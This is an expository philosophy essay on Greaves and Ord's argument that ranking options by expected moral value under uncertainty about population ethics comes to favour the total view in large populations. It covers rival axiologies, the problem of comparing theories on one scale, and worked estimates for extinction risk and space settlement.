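# Greaves and Ord on population ethics under moral uncertainty

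## The theories of population and the rule for choosing between them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people, and which people, will ever live. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice. So does a government setting climate policy, since a hotter planet may support fewer people. Human extinction is the extreme case. Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would be terrible for its victims. But it would also prevent the existence of all the people who might have come later, and philosophers disagree about how bad that is, or whether it is bad at all.

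Philosophers disagree over population axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in how many people, or which people, ever exist. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), the Oxford philosophers Greaves and Ord ask how to choose between options when one is unsure which theory is right. One method is to rank options by expected moral value, weighting an option's value on each theory by one's degree of belief in that theory. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being in it. Greaves and Ord conclude that as the number of lives at stake grows, the ranking by expected moral value comes to agree with the total view (or, strictly, with a close relative of it), even if one thinks the total view is probably false.

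### The theories

Each theory that Greaves and Ord compare has a formula for the value of an outcome. In these formulas, n is the number of past, present and future people in the outcome, and w is their average lifetime well-being, on a scale where zero is the point at which a life becomes worth living.

| Theory | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Total view | w × n |
| Average view | w |
| Variable value I | w × g(n), where g keeps rising, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling |
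| Variable value II | f(w) × g(n), where f also rises ever more slowly |
| Presentism | total well-being of the people who exist at the time of the choice |
| Necessitarianism | total well-being of the people who exist whichever option one takes |
| Critical-level view | (w − α) × n, where α is a fixed level of well-being |

The total and average views agree whenever the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies. Ten billion people at level 50 have a total well-being of 500 billion. According to the total view, a world where everyone is at level 0.1, with a life barely worth living, is better than this if it has more than five trillion people. Derek Parfit set out this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any world, however large and happy, there is a better one in which nobody has a life more than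 barely worth living. Much of the work in population ethics since then has been an attempt to avoid this conclusion.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has another implication that Greaves, in the survey *Population axiology*, considers at least as bad. In a population of 100 people at level 50, adding one person whose life is worse than nothing, at −10, lowers the average to about 49.4. Adding fifty people with decent lives at 20 lowers it to 40. The average view therefore implies that it is better to create the one miserable person than the fifty contented ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

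Thomas Hurka proposed the two variable-value views as compromises. On both, extra people add a lot of value to a small population and very little to a huge one. In the first version, a population's value is its average well-being multiplied by g(n). Suppose g(n) is 1,000n/(n + 1,000), which stays below 1,000 however large n gets. A thousand people at level 50 have a value of 25,000, while no number of people at level 0.1 can reach 100, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The second version is the same except that gains in average well-being also count for less and less as the average rises. For large populations, both views behave much like the average view, so they also imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

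Presentism counts only people who already exist, and necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever is chosen. Both are person-affecting views, motivated by Jan Narveson's thought that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". (Greaves and Ord describe presentism in words as covering past people too, though their formula leaves them out. This makes little difference, since past lives are the same on every option they consider.) Greaves finds both views deeply implausible. If a choice affects only future people, presentism ranks a future of bliss and a future of torment as equally good. More strangely, necessitarianism can make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose one person is slightly better off in B than in A, while a second person is vastly better off in A. If only A and B are available, both people count and A is better. If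 there is also an option C in which the second person never exists, that person no longer counts, and B is better than A.

Critical-level views, which John Broome and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended, modify the total view so that a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds a critical level, α. Setting α at zero gives the total view, but defenders of critical-level views set it above zero, so that lives barely worth living count against an outcome. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it. The views still imply a weaker version, in which a vast population living barely above α is better than any happy world, and if α is low this is hardly an improvement. A high α creates a different problem. With α at 10, adding a thousand people at level 5 lowers the value of the world by 5,000, while adding ten people in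 agony at −50 lowers it by only 600. Thornley argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that critical-level views cannot avoid repugnant and sadistic conclusions of this sort.

All of these are theories of what is good, and they leave open what anyone ought to do. Someone who holds the total view, for example, may still think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Greaves and Ord also consider only theories that measure how much better one outcome is than another and rank every pair of outcomes without cycles. They acknowledge that the ranking requirement has a real drawback, because it excludes the views of philosophers such as David Heyd and Larry Temkin, on which some populations are incomparable or "better than" can form a cycle. They leave out "actualist" theories too, on which the value of an outcome depends on which outcome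 actually comes about, though they expect that including them would change little.

### Why uncertainty is reasonable

Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory without such drawbacks, which he called Theory X. A series of impossibility theorems has made that hope hard to sustain. A short argument from two principles in Greaves's survey gives a sense of these theorems. The first principle is that adding people with lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off, does not make things worse. The second is that a population with a higher total welfare, shared equally, is better than a population of the same size with a lower total.

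Suppose a population has 100 people at level 50. By the principle about additions, adding 9,900 people at level 1 makes the outcome no worse, and the total is then 14,900. By the principle about equal shares, it would be better for all 10,000 people to live at level 1.5, for a total of 15,000. A world of 10,000 drab lives is therefore better than the original world of 100 excellent ones. The same steps work from any starting point, with enough added people at a low enough level. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to give up one of the two principles or deny that "better than" is transitive. Giving up the principle about additions doesn't settle the matter, because some of the theorems replace it with a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion.

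The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion but satisfies all the theorems' other conditions, so accepting that conclusion is enough to avoid every theorem. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, think the intuition against it is a bias we should learn to distrust. Greaves and Ord infer that any honest inquirer must be uncertain. This is perhaps a little hasty, because the theorems show that every theory has a drawback, and someone might find one drawback much less serious than the rest. But being fairly confident still falls well short of certainty, and the argument to come requires only some credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the total view or a critical-level view.

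### Four answers for someone who is unsure

One view is that a person who doesn't know which theory is true should still be guided by the true one, whether or not anyone can tell which it is. Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Elinor Mason defend this view in the wider debate on moral uncertainty. It doesn't help the uncertain person, and its defenders reply that no further help is available.

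A more practical suggestion is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely, a rule called My Favourite Theory. If there are many theories and the favorite has a credence of only 10 percent, following the rule can mean taking an option that one is 90 percent sure is much worse. The result also depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, imagine someone with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under the rule, this person should kill. They then learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and give each 30 percent credence. The theory that forbids killing is now their favorite, so under the rule they should not kill, even though their views about killing have not changed.

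Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, answered that two theories count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. MacAskill and Ord think this makes the problem worse. Take someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. If they are unsure exactly how much more, the 98 percent may split into 98 theories with 1 percent each, which differ only in rare cases. Utilitarianism then becomes the favorite, and under the rule the person must follow it even where all 98 other theories imply that doing so is wrong. Gustafsson has since argued against the rule in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022).

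One could also follow the theory one outright believes. This rule has the same difficulty about counting theories. It also gives no advice to people who don't outright believe any theory, which will include most careful people in a field as unsettled as population axiology.

Greaves and Ord prefer a fourth answer, expected moral value (EMV). Multiply the value of an option on each theory by one's credence in that theory, and add up the results:

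EMV(X) = c₁V₁(X) + c₂V₂(X) + … + cₖVₖ(X)

Here c₁ is the credence in the first theory, V₁(X) is the value of X according to that theory, and so on. The sum depends both on how much credence one has in the theories that favor an option and on how large the differences in value are. If one has 60 percent credence in theories on which A is slightly better than B, and A is vastly worse on the rest, B can still have the higher sum.

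Greaves and Ord defend EMV partly by pointing to the failings of its rivals and partly by analogy. Expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and they find it just as plausible for uncertainty about value. MacAskill and Ord argue for the analogy at length. Suppose someone thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and is unsure whether chickens are persons, but can't tell whether the doubt is about what chickens feel or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if whether they should eat chicken depended on which kind of doubt it was. It also doesn't matter that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but to someone who doesn't know the digit, a dollar is a fair price for a bet that pays ten dollars if it is a 7.

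In another of their cases, a doctor has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human produces 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100, and splitting it gives each of them 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts in full. The expected values are 50 for treating the human, 50 for treating the chimpanzee and 73.5 for splitting the vial. Splitting seems sensible, but it is not the best option on either moral view, so a rival rule that picks one theory and follows it will never select it.

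EMV is a special case of a more general rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat as the default for acting under moral uncertainty. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of one's reasons for choosing it, all things considered, so it covers rights, promises and duties to family as well as the goodness of outcomes. EMV applies the same calculation to goodness alone. It ranks outcomes, and a person may then maximize, settle for good enough, or respect side constraints, as their wider moral views require. Defenders of MEC claim that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way, so if the right treatment of factual risk turned out not to be plain expected value, they would change the rule for moral uncertainty to match.

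### Putting rival theories on one scale

Adding up values from different theories requires a common unit, and it isn't obvious that one exists. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two small populations.

| | Average well-being | People | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

Someone with equal credence in the total and average views might calculate as follows:

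EMV(B) − EMV(A) = ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

So B wins. But if we multiply every value on the average view by a million, A is still better than B on that view, and the ratios between the gaps in value stay the same. The new numbers represent the same view because, as MacAskill (2014) explains in *Normative Uncertainty*, the values on a theory of this kind are fixed only up to a choice of unit and zero point, like temperatures. However, the first term of the sum becomes −12.5 million, so A wins. Any multiplier above 8 is enough to change the result.

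This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, or how to measure one theory's differences in value on another theory's scale. James Hudson, Edward Gracely and others have argued that no such measurement is possible. If they are right, EMV is untenable, as Greaves and Ord admit. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that people already compare the stakes on two moral views when they say that killing animals is a much graver wrong if animals have rights than if they don't.

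A content-based comparison starts from something that two theories agree on. The total view and presentism both count the well-being of people alive now, so it is natural to give one unit of that well-being the same value on both. It then follows that helping ten future people is worth ten times as much on the total view as helping one present person, if each is helped by the same amount, and worth nothing on presentism. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, develops a similar approach that also draws on the deeper commitments behind each theory's values.

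MacAskill and colleagues note that the method works badly for the total and average views. A cup of tea that adds one unit to somebody's life adds one unit on the total view, but on the average view it adds one unit divided by the number of people. To equate the two, one has to pick a population size, and neither theory favors the size of A over the size of B. If one picks four, the size of A, the average view gets a multiplier of 4 and B wins by 50. If one picks sixteen, the size of B, A wins by 100.

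Structural comparisons are based only on the pattern of values each theory assigns to the options, not on what the theory is about. One might rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same in each, or, as Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Ord have proposed, so that the variance is the same. This can be done even for theories that share no common ground. If one equalizes only the gap between A and B, the two views cancel out and a person with equal credence in them faces a tie.

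On the universal-scale approach, the values that moral theories assign lie on a shared scale from the start. "The average view" then names a family of theories that share every ranking and ratio but differ in the size of the stakes they assign. The version with the million-fold multiplier is a distinct member of this family, which one can consider and find incredible. Comparing theories then becomes a question of which versions deserve one's credence. MacAskill and colleagues defend an account of this kind, modeled on the idea that an object's mass is a real property of it and not just a relation to other masses. They concede that it explains what makes a comparison true but offers little guidance on finding out which comparisons are true. For that they rely on intuition and argument, as elsewhere in ethics.

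Another view, subjectivism about comparisons, fits most naturally with a universal scale. Some philosophers of probability hold that a rational person must have some set of credences but may choose among many sets. Subjectivists say the same about exchange rates between theories. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, supports this view with a theorem like those that underlie ordinary expected utility theory.

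Greaves and Ord do not choose between these accounts. For their main argument, they need only some exchange rate between theories that does not change as the population grows.

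## How the total view outweighs its rivals as populations grow

When someone ranks options by expected moral value (EMV), a theory they think improbable can still determine their choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. In the simplest case, someone has 99.9 percent credence in a theory on which all options are equally good. That theory adds the same amount to every option's EMV, so the ranking depends only on the theories that share the remaining 0.1 percent.

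As the number of people grows, the gap between the theories' stakes widens, even though the theories are in their ordinary form and the exchange rate between them stays fixed. This kind of overpowering is harder to dismiss than the kind caused by inflating a theory, as in the million-fold version of the average view in the previous section, because one can answer that such a "hysterical" version deserves almost no credence. Greaves and Ord show the effect of population growth in three scenarios, at first leaving out every critical-level view except the total view itself.

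### Adding one life

Suppose N people have an average well-being of 50, and one can add a person at 25 without affecting anyone else. On the total view this is a gain of 25, whatever N is. On the average view it is a loss:

(50N + 25)/(N + 1) − 50 = −25/(N + 1)

The loss is 2.5 with an initial population of nine and about 0.000025 with a million. Presentism and necessitarianism imply no change, since the new person does not yet exist and their existence depends on the choice being made.

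Suppose someone has 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the average view, and we multiply the average view's scale by a million in its favor.

EMV(add) − EMV(don't add) = 0.01 × 25 − 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 25/(N + 1)

This is positive once N + 1 exceeds 99 million. Lowering the credence in the total view to one in a million raises the threshold to about a trillion, but a threshold exists for any credence above zero.

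The influence of the variable-value views also shrinks as the population grows, though a little later. With the example formula from the previous section, where g(n) is 1,000n/(n + 1,000), adding the new person is a gain in a population below 1,000 and a loss above it. The loss peaks at about 3.1, in a population of roughly 3,000, and then shrinks towards zero. So none of these theories assigns a fixed loss to the extra person, and in a large enough population the total view determines the overall verdict.

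Under EMV, someone torn between the total and average views should be most reluctant to add a below-average life when the population is small. Greaves and Ord point out that this reverses the common intuition that adding such a life improves a small population and worsens a large one. Hurka designed the variable-value views partly to fit that intuition.

### Risking extinction and settling space

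In the second scenario, a policy makes the present generation slightly better off but carries a small risk of extinction. Say 1,000 people are alive and each would gain 1 unit. The policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing D future people, each at level 50, from existing. On presentism the policy is a gain of 1,000 however large D is, while on the total view it is a gain of 1,000 minus an expected loss of 0.05 × D.

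If a unit of well-being for a present person counts the same on both theories, someone with 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in presentism should reject the policy once D exceeds two million. Multiplying presentism's scale by a million raises this threshold to about two trillion. Necessitarianism gives the same result as presentism here, because the present generation exists on either option. The average view supports the same choice as the total view, because Greaves and Ord assume that future people will be better off than present ones, so losing them would lower the average.

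The third scenario is space settlement, in which present people pay for missions that found new populations on other planets. The settlers' lives need only be worth living. Suppose Earth has 1,000 people at well-being level 50 and the settlers are at level 1. Each settler adds one unit to total well-being, so the total can rise without limit. The average falls towards 1, so the loss on the average view never reaches 49. With the same formula for g, the first variable-value view gives Earth's population a value of 25,000, and the loss can't exceed that. On the person-affecting views, the loss is whatever present people sacrifice.

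So the total view prevails here for a different reason than in the first scenario, where its stake was constant and the losses on rival theories shrank toward zero. In this scenario, those losses may grow for a while but stay below a fixed limit, while the total view's stake grows without limit. The results also hold for versions of these theories that give extra weight to the worse off.

Greaves and Ord also conclude that the margin in favor of the total view's preferred option grows without bound. This matters because real choices rarely decide for certain whether humanity survives or spreads. If a mission has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to settlement, a large enough number of potential settlers makes up for the low probability. In the first scenario, however, the margin levels off. With 1 percent credence in the total view, it can never exceed 0.25 (1 percent of 25).

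The other conclusion is that once the total view's preferred option has the higher EMV, it continues to have the higher EMV as the population grows. This holds if the rival is the average view or a person-affecting view, but it can fail in the first scenario if the rival is a variable-value view. With 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the variable-value view above, adding the person has the higher EMV up to a population of about 1,040, the lower EMV from there to about 96,000, and the higher EMV beyond that. The exception doesn't change the result in the limit, but someone who finds that the two views agree at one population size can't assume that the result holds at larger ones.

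### A scale that grows with the population

All of this assumes an exchange rate that doesn't depend on the size of the population. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden uses the total and average views to argue that no principled rate exists. If neither formula is rescaled, it is right to raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, unless one is more than 99.99999999 percent sure of the average view. Hedden calls this crazy. Multiplying the average view's scale by a large number only moves the point at which the total view outweighs it, and Hedden thinks any choice of that point is arbitrary.

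As the previous section explained, matching the two views on benefits to people multiplies the average view's scale by whatever population size one picks. Hedden gets contradictory scales this way from worlds of one person and worlds of two. One natural choice is N, the number of people who already exist, because helping any of them then counts equally on both views. With that choice, the average view's loss from adding the person at 25 is 25N/(N + 1), which approaches 25 instead of zero as N grows. Someone with 1 percent credence in the total view should therefore not add the person at any population size, and the total view outweighs the average view in large populations only if it has more than about half the credence.

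Tarsney and Thomas (2024) help to explain why in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They prove that if a choice leaves a large population unaffected, the average view ranks the options almost exactly as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at that population's average. In the example that level is 50, so a person at 25 falls short by 25. On the average view's usual scale, this shortfall matters less as N grows. Multiplying the view's values by N keeps the shortfall's importance constant, so the view also behaves like a critical-level view in the EMV sum.

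The extinction result is more robust. The main views that oppose it are the person-affecting views, and the example above already matched those with the total view on benefits to existing people. That rate stays at one to one however many people might live later. For the average view, if N is the number of people who have lived so far, N doesn't change as D grows. If N includes everyone who will ever live, the average view's scale grows with D, but this only strengthens the case against the risky policy, because future people are better off than present ones. The result could fail if future people were worse off, because the loss from their existence on the average view would then grow as fast as the gain on the total view. The space settlement result has the same weakness if the settlers are worse off than average and the scale grows with their number.

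A more sweeping objection draws on MacAskill and colleagues' suggestion that theories with no natural common unit should be rescaled to have the same variance across the available options. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that a choice between two options then has the same stakes on every theory that ranks one above the other. EMV therefore amounts to a vote weighted by credence, and Mogensen concludes that the large-population result is less robust than it appears. But MacAskill and colleagues reserve this method for theories that can't be compared any other way. The total view and presentism do have a natural common unit, so the objection has most force against the result about adding one life and least against the one about extinction.

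### The effective critical level

On critical-level views, the stakes keep growing with the population, just as they do on the total view. Suppose one has 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a view with critical level α, and a unit of well-being counts the same on both. For n people with a total well-being of W, the two theories together contribute:

0.4 × W + 0.1 × (W − αn) = 0.5 × (W − (α/5) × n)

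Fifty percent credence in a single view with critical level α/5 would contribute exactly that. In general, spreading credence over several critical-level views has the same effect as placing it all in one such view, whose level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. This average is called the effective critical level. Strictly speaking, the critical-level view with this level outweighs the other theories in large populations, and it is the total view only if the average is zero.

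Whether the difference matters depends on how good the additional lives are. If α is 10, the effective level in this example is 2, so people at level 5 still count in favor of a larger population. If the credences are reversed, with 10 percent in the total view and 40 percent in the view with α at 10, the effective level is 8, and people at level 5 count against a larger population. If the future would contain enough of them, the risky policy then ranks higher, even if one's remaining credence is in theories that favor survival.

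Greaves and Ord think such a reversal unlikely, because future people will probably live well above any plausible average of critical levels. Mogensen is less comfortable with that assumption. No plausible critical-level theory has a negative critical level, so uncertainty can only raise the effective level above zero, and a level high enough to block the Repugnant Conclusion may be higher than many lives can reach. Mogensen suggests that most wild animals would fall below it, and possibly many people alive today. So would the short-lived copies of human minds that do most of the work in a future described by the economist Robin Hanson. But counting animals can also support the case for survival, because human civilization reduces the number of wild animals, which counts in its favor if their lives fall below the critical level.

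### Theories that escape

To avoid being outweighed by the total view in the extinction scenario, a theory must imply that the risky policy is better by an amount that grows without limit as the threatened future population grows. Negating the total view would produce such a theory, but nobody would believe it. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory other than critical-level views meets the condition.

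This seems too quick, because any theory that adds up suffering across people and gives it enough weight can meet the condition. For example, 99 in every 100 lives in some future might contain 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while the other contains 5 of happiness and 25 of suffering. The table shows what an average life in that future is worth on four theories. The last column shows how much credence the total view needs to prevail when credence is split between it and the theory in that row.

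| Theory | Value per future life | Credence the total view needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 49.3 | – |
| Only suffering counts | −10.15 | about 17% |
| Suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | −42.05 | about 46% |
| Lives not worth living count, good lives don't | −0.2 | about 0.4% |

Doubling the number of future people doubles the stakes under every theory, so beyond a certain point population size makes no difference. The result then depends on credence, the value per life and the exchange rate. The exchange rate in the third row, for example, is based on the assumption that a unit of happiness counts the same on both theories. If a unit of suffering counts the same instead, the 46 percent falls to about 8 percent.

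Some egalitarian theories could outweigh the total view. If a theory subtracts value for every gap in well-being between two people, doubling a population roughly quadruples the number of gaps but only doubles total well-being. Mogensen notes that inequality measured by adding up these gaps counts in favor of extinction, whereas a measure that averages them, such as the Gini coefficient, need not. One reply, from Gustaf Arrhenius, is that pairs of equally well-off people should count as a good, which could offset the gaps.

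How much credence do the suffering-focused theories deserve? Few philosophers now accept that only suffering counts. The best-known objection, from R. N. Smart in 1958, is that it would then be better if a weapon killed everyone instantly and painlessly. (As Mogensen points out, the weapon would have to kill all sentient creatures. Human extinction alone might leave more suffering behind, so even this theory doesn't automatically favor the risky policy.)

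The case for giving suffering extra weight is stronger. The total view implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of very happy people, there is a better one with a larger number of people in agony, plus a vast number of lives barely worth living. Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't prevent this, since enough additional lives barely worth living would still outweigh it. To avoid the conclusion, one has to hold that no amount of good can compensate for some suffering.

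Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives that view from premises that many people would accept. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, meaning lives only just not worth living. If "at least as good as" is complete and transitive, and unaffected people make no difference to the ranking, a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. (If one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones, ten would be no worse than ten thousand, and so on, contrary to the premise.) The second premise is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. It follows that one tortured life outweighs any number of good lives.

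Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since at least one future life will almost certainly be terrible. A defender could restrict the conclusion to suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever endure it, or could add that a theory of value doesn't settle what we ought to do. Jamie Mayerfeld supports the view with a thought experiment of William James's, in which millions of people are kept happy on the condition that one lost soul is tortured. Mogensen considers a similar story by Ursula K. Le Guin, in which a city's happiness depends on one child's misery, and suspects that we recoil from it because the citizens are using the child. Mogensen finds that the reaction fades if the child is far away and her suffering does nothing for the city. One can also reject the second premise and hold that some lives are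 good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. If one accepts the conclusion, it is hard to include it in the EMV sum. With infinite stakes, it would outweigh the total view at any credence above zero.

The last row of the table is a simple version of the Asymmetry, the view that bad lives count against an outcome but good lives don't count for it. Many people find it intuitive, and Nils Holtug has argued that it favors extinction, because some future lives will be miserable and the happy ones can't make up for them. John Broome objected that if adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding a person at level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 must be equally good, although the second is better for that person and worse for nobody. Many defenders of the Asymmetry respond that a world with an extra good life is neither better than, worse than, nor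 exactly as good as the world without it.

On that version the argument for extinction no longer works. Adding one person at level −1 and one at level 5 is plausibly better than adding two people at level 1, since one person gains more than the other loses. Adding the two people at level 1 isn't worse than adding nobody, so adding the mixed pair can't be worse than adding nobody. Mogensen uses a case like this to show that good lives can cancel out bad ones without counting as good themselves. But they can also cancel out benefits, which makes it just as hard to show that survival is better.

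*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops another version of the Asymmetry, which concerns what we ought to do. It says that we should avoid creating bad lives but aren't required to create good ones. Hedden argues that theories with such optional acts can't be put into an expected-value sum. Suppose giving to charity is optional, but giving promptly is better than giving late. Keeping the money would then have to be equal in value to both, which is impossible if one is better than the other. The same problem arises when the options are having no child, a happy child or a happier one. Greaves and Ord excluded incomplete theories because they knew of no satisfactory way to handle them under uncertainty, so their result doesn't show that the total view outweighs the more defensible forms of the Asymmetry.

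## Extinction risk, space settlement and the case for longtermism

Greaves and Ord make two rough estimates to address whether the populations in real decisions are large enough for their results about very large populations to apply. For simplicity, they imagine someone who has credence only in the total view and a person-affecting view, and they assume that a unit of well-being for a present person counts the same on both.

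### The extinction estimate

Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century who each live for a hundred years. That is 10,000 centuries and 70 trillion future lives. A precaution that lowers the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves 700 million of those lives in expectation. It requires everyone now alive to give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being, which is equivalent to about five weeks of life each, or seven million whole lives across seven billion people.

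On the person-affecting view, the precaution is simply a loss of seven million lives' worth of well-being. On the total view it is a gain of 700 million minus the same seven million, which is 99 times as large as that loss. The precaution therefore has the higher EMV as long as one gives the total view at least a hundredth of the credence one gives the person-affecting view. Because the theories agree about the cost, the calculation reduces to a short formula:

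credence needed = share of well-being given up ÷ (cut in risk × number of future generations)

Here that is 0.001 ÷ (0.00001 × 10,000), or 1 percent. A future one-tenth as long has the same effect as a precaution that is one-tenth as effective or costs ten times as much. The table varies only the length of the future. Its second column gives the constant risk of extinction per century that would produce a future of that length.

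| Expected future | Risk per century | Expected lives saved | Total view's gain to person-affecting view's loss | Credence the total view needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | 7 billion | 999 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 10,000 | 700 million | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 70 million | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100 | 7 million | 0 | a tie even at 100% |

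If humanity's expected survival time is below 10,000 years, the total view also counts against the precaution. Greaves and Ord consider an estimate of a million years conservative, if anything. *Homo sapiens* is already about 200,000 years old, the average mammalian species lasts one to two million years, and the Sun will not dry out the Earth for over a billion years. Because the estimate is an average over possible futures, a 1 percent chance of surviving for a billion years would alone add ten million years to it.

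The paper models extinction as the absence of any later generation, with present people living out their lives, but a real extinction event would probably kill them. If they have half their lives left on average, the precaution saves another 35,000 lives' worth of well-being in expectation, which counts on both theories. This is far less than the seven million lives' worth that the precaution sacrifices, but it means that person-affecting views alone can justify precautions that require much smaller sacrifices. For a cut in risk of 1 in 100,000, the person-affecting view would justify a sacrifice of about four hours of life per person, and the total view would justify ten years. Someone with 1 percent credence in the total view should be willing to give up about five weeks, so the argument from moral uncertainty matters most for precautions that require more than a few hours per person.

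### The settlement estimate

Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity could settle one in a million of the planets in our galaxy, or about 100,000. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average and has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. Over those 2,000 centuries, one settlement produces 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 100 times the well-being of a single generation on Earth. All 100,000 settlements together produce ten million times the well-being of that generation. To start settlement, present people accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a hundred years, which is a tenth of one generation's well-being. The gain is 100 million times the loss, so a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the total view is enough to favor settlement.

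Greaves and Ord add that the total view would still prevail, for any remotely reasonable credences, if there were only ten settlements and each lasted a thousand years. Together, the settlements would produce five generations' worth of well-being, which is 50 times the cost. If the mission is certain to succeed, the total view therefore needs a credence of only 2 percent to prevail. With a one-in-ten chance of success, it needs 20 percent. In the original version, by contrast, even a one-in-a-million chance of success leaves the expected gain at 100 times the cost.

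The settlement estimate is more sensitive than the extinction estimate to critical-level views, because the settlers' lives are worse. If people on Earth are at welfare level 50, the settlers are at 25. An effective critical level of 8, as in one of the previous section's examples, removes about a third of the gain. An effective critical level above 25 makes every settler count against the project.

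### What happens under other comparisons

Both estimates depend on the content-based comparison. If a structural method equalizes the stakes of just two options, the ratio of 99 to 1 no longer affects EMV, and the theory with the higher credence determines which option EMV favors (see the previous section).

Adding a third option can make the credence that the total view needs to prevail very low or very high. Suppose one scales the two theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both, and the third option is a policy that would halve present people's well-being without affecting the future. Both theories rate this as a disaster of similar size, so the scales barely change, and the total view needs a credence of only about 1.2 percent. If the third option is instead to let humanity die out after the present generation, it is 70 trillion lives worse than doing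 nothing on the total view and no worse on the person-affecting view. Rescaling then shrinks the precaution's gain on the total view almost to nothing, and the total view needs a credence of more than 99.99 percent. Either option has this effect even if nobody is tempted to choose it. Greaves and Ord say only that overpowering can occur on some structural methods. The result depends on whether one equalizes ranges or variances, over which options, and with what weights, and they omit the details as messy and "not especially illuminating".

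In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warns against drawing quick practical conclusions from moral uncertainty, partly because different moral questions interact. The book by MacAskill and colleagues makes the same point using vegetarianism. Eating meat seems to risk a serious wrong for a small pleasure, so even someone who doubts that animals matter should apparently avoid it. But buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, which is good on the total view if the animals have happy lives. The extinction estimate leaves out such interactions. For example, moral uncertainty is also a reason to give extra weight to people who are badly off. If the cost of the precaution fell on the poor and their losses counted double, the credence needed to justify it would double.

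MacAskill also worries that there are rival exchange rates between moral theories. Suppose that on ordinary morality an animal's welfare has one ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's. A theory that weights them equally could raise the animal's weight or lower the human's, and eating meat is a grave wrong only on the version that raises the animal's. The total view likewise has two versions. In one, future people matter as much as present people do on the person-affecting view. In the other, everyone matters a ten-thousandth as much as that, and the total view needs about 99 percent credence to support the precaution.

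The low-stakes version of the total view doesn't seem very credible, because people who come to believe that future generations matter don't usually conclude that suffering today matters ten thousand times less than they had thought. And someone who divides their credence in the total view equally between the two versions still needs only about 2 percent in total, because the high-stakes version accounts for nearly all of the view's influence on the result. MacAskill partly accepts this reply, but worries that relying on a high-stakes version in which one has very little credence comes close to fanaticism.

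### The argument in longtermist writing

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill considers population ethics crucial to longtermism because "it greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). Greaves, Ord and MacAskill have all written in support of longtermist priorities, but they have mostly used arguments other than the one in the 2017 paper.

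Greaves's slides for a 2016 talk, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, contrast a "dismissive" view of extinction, on which only the suffering involved is bad, with a "serious" view, on which the loss of future lives is astronomically worse. As an example of what the serious view might imply, the slides equate that loss with 100,000 times the value of improving all lives by 10 percent for a century. This again corresponds to a million-year future, since 100,000 times a tenth of a century's well-being is 10,000 centuries' worth. Greaves defends the serious view without appealing to uncertainty, arguing that "there's no coherent person-affecting axiology" and that the total view is arguably the front-runner.

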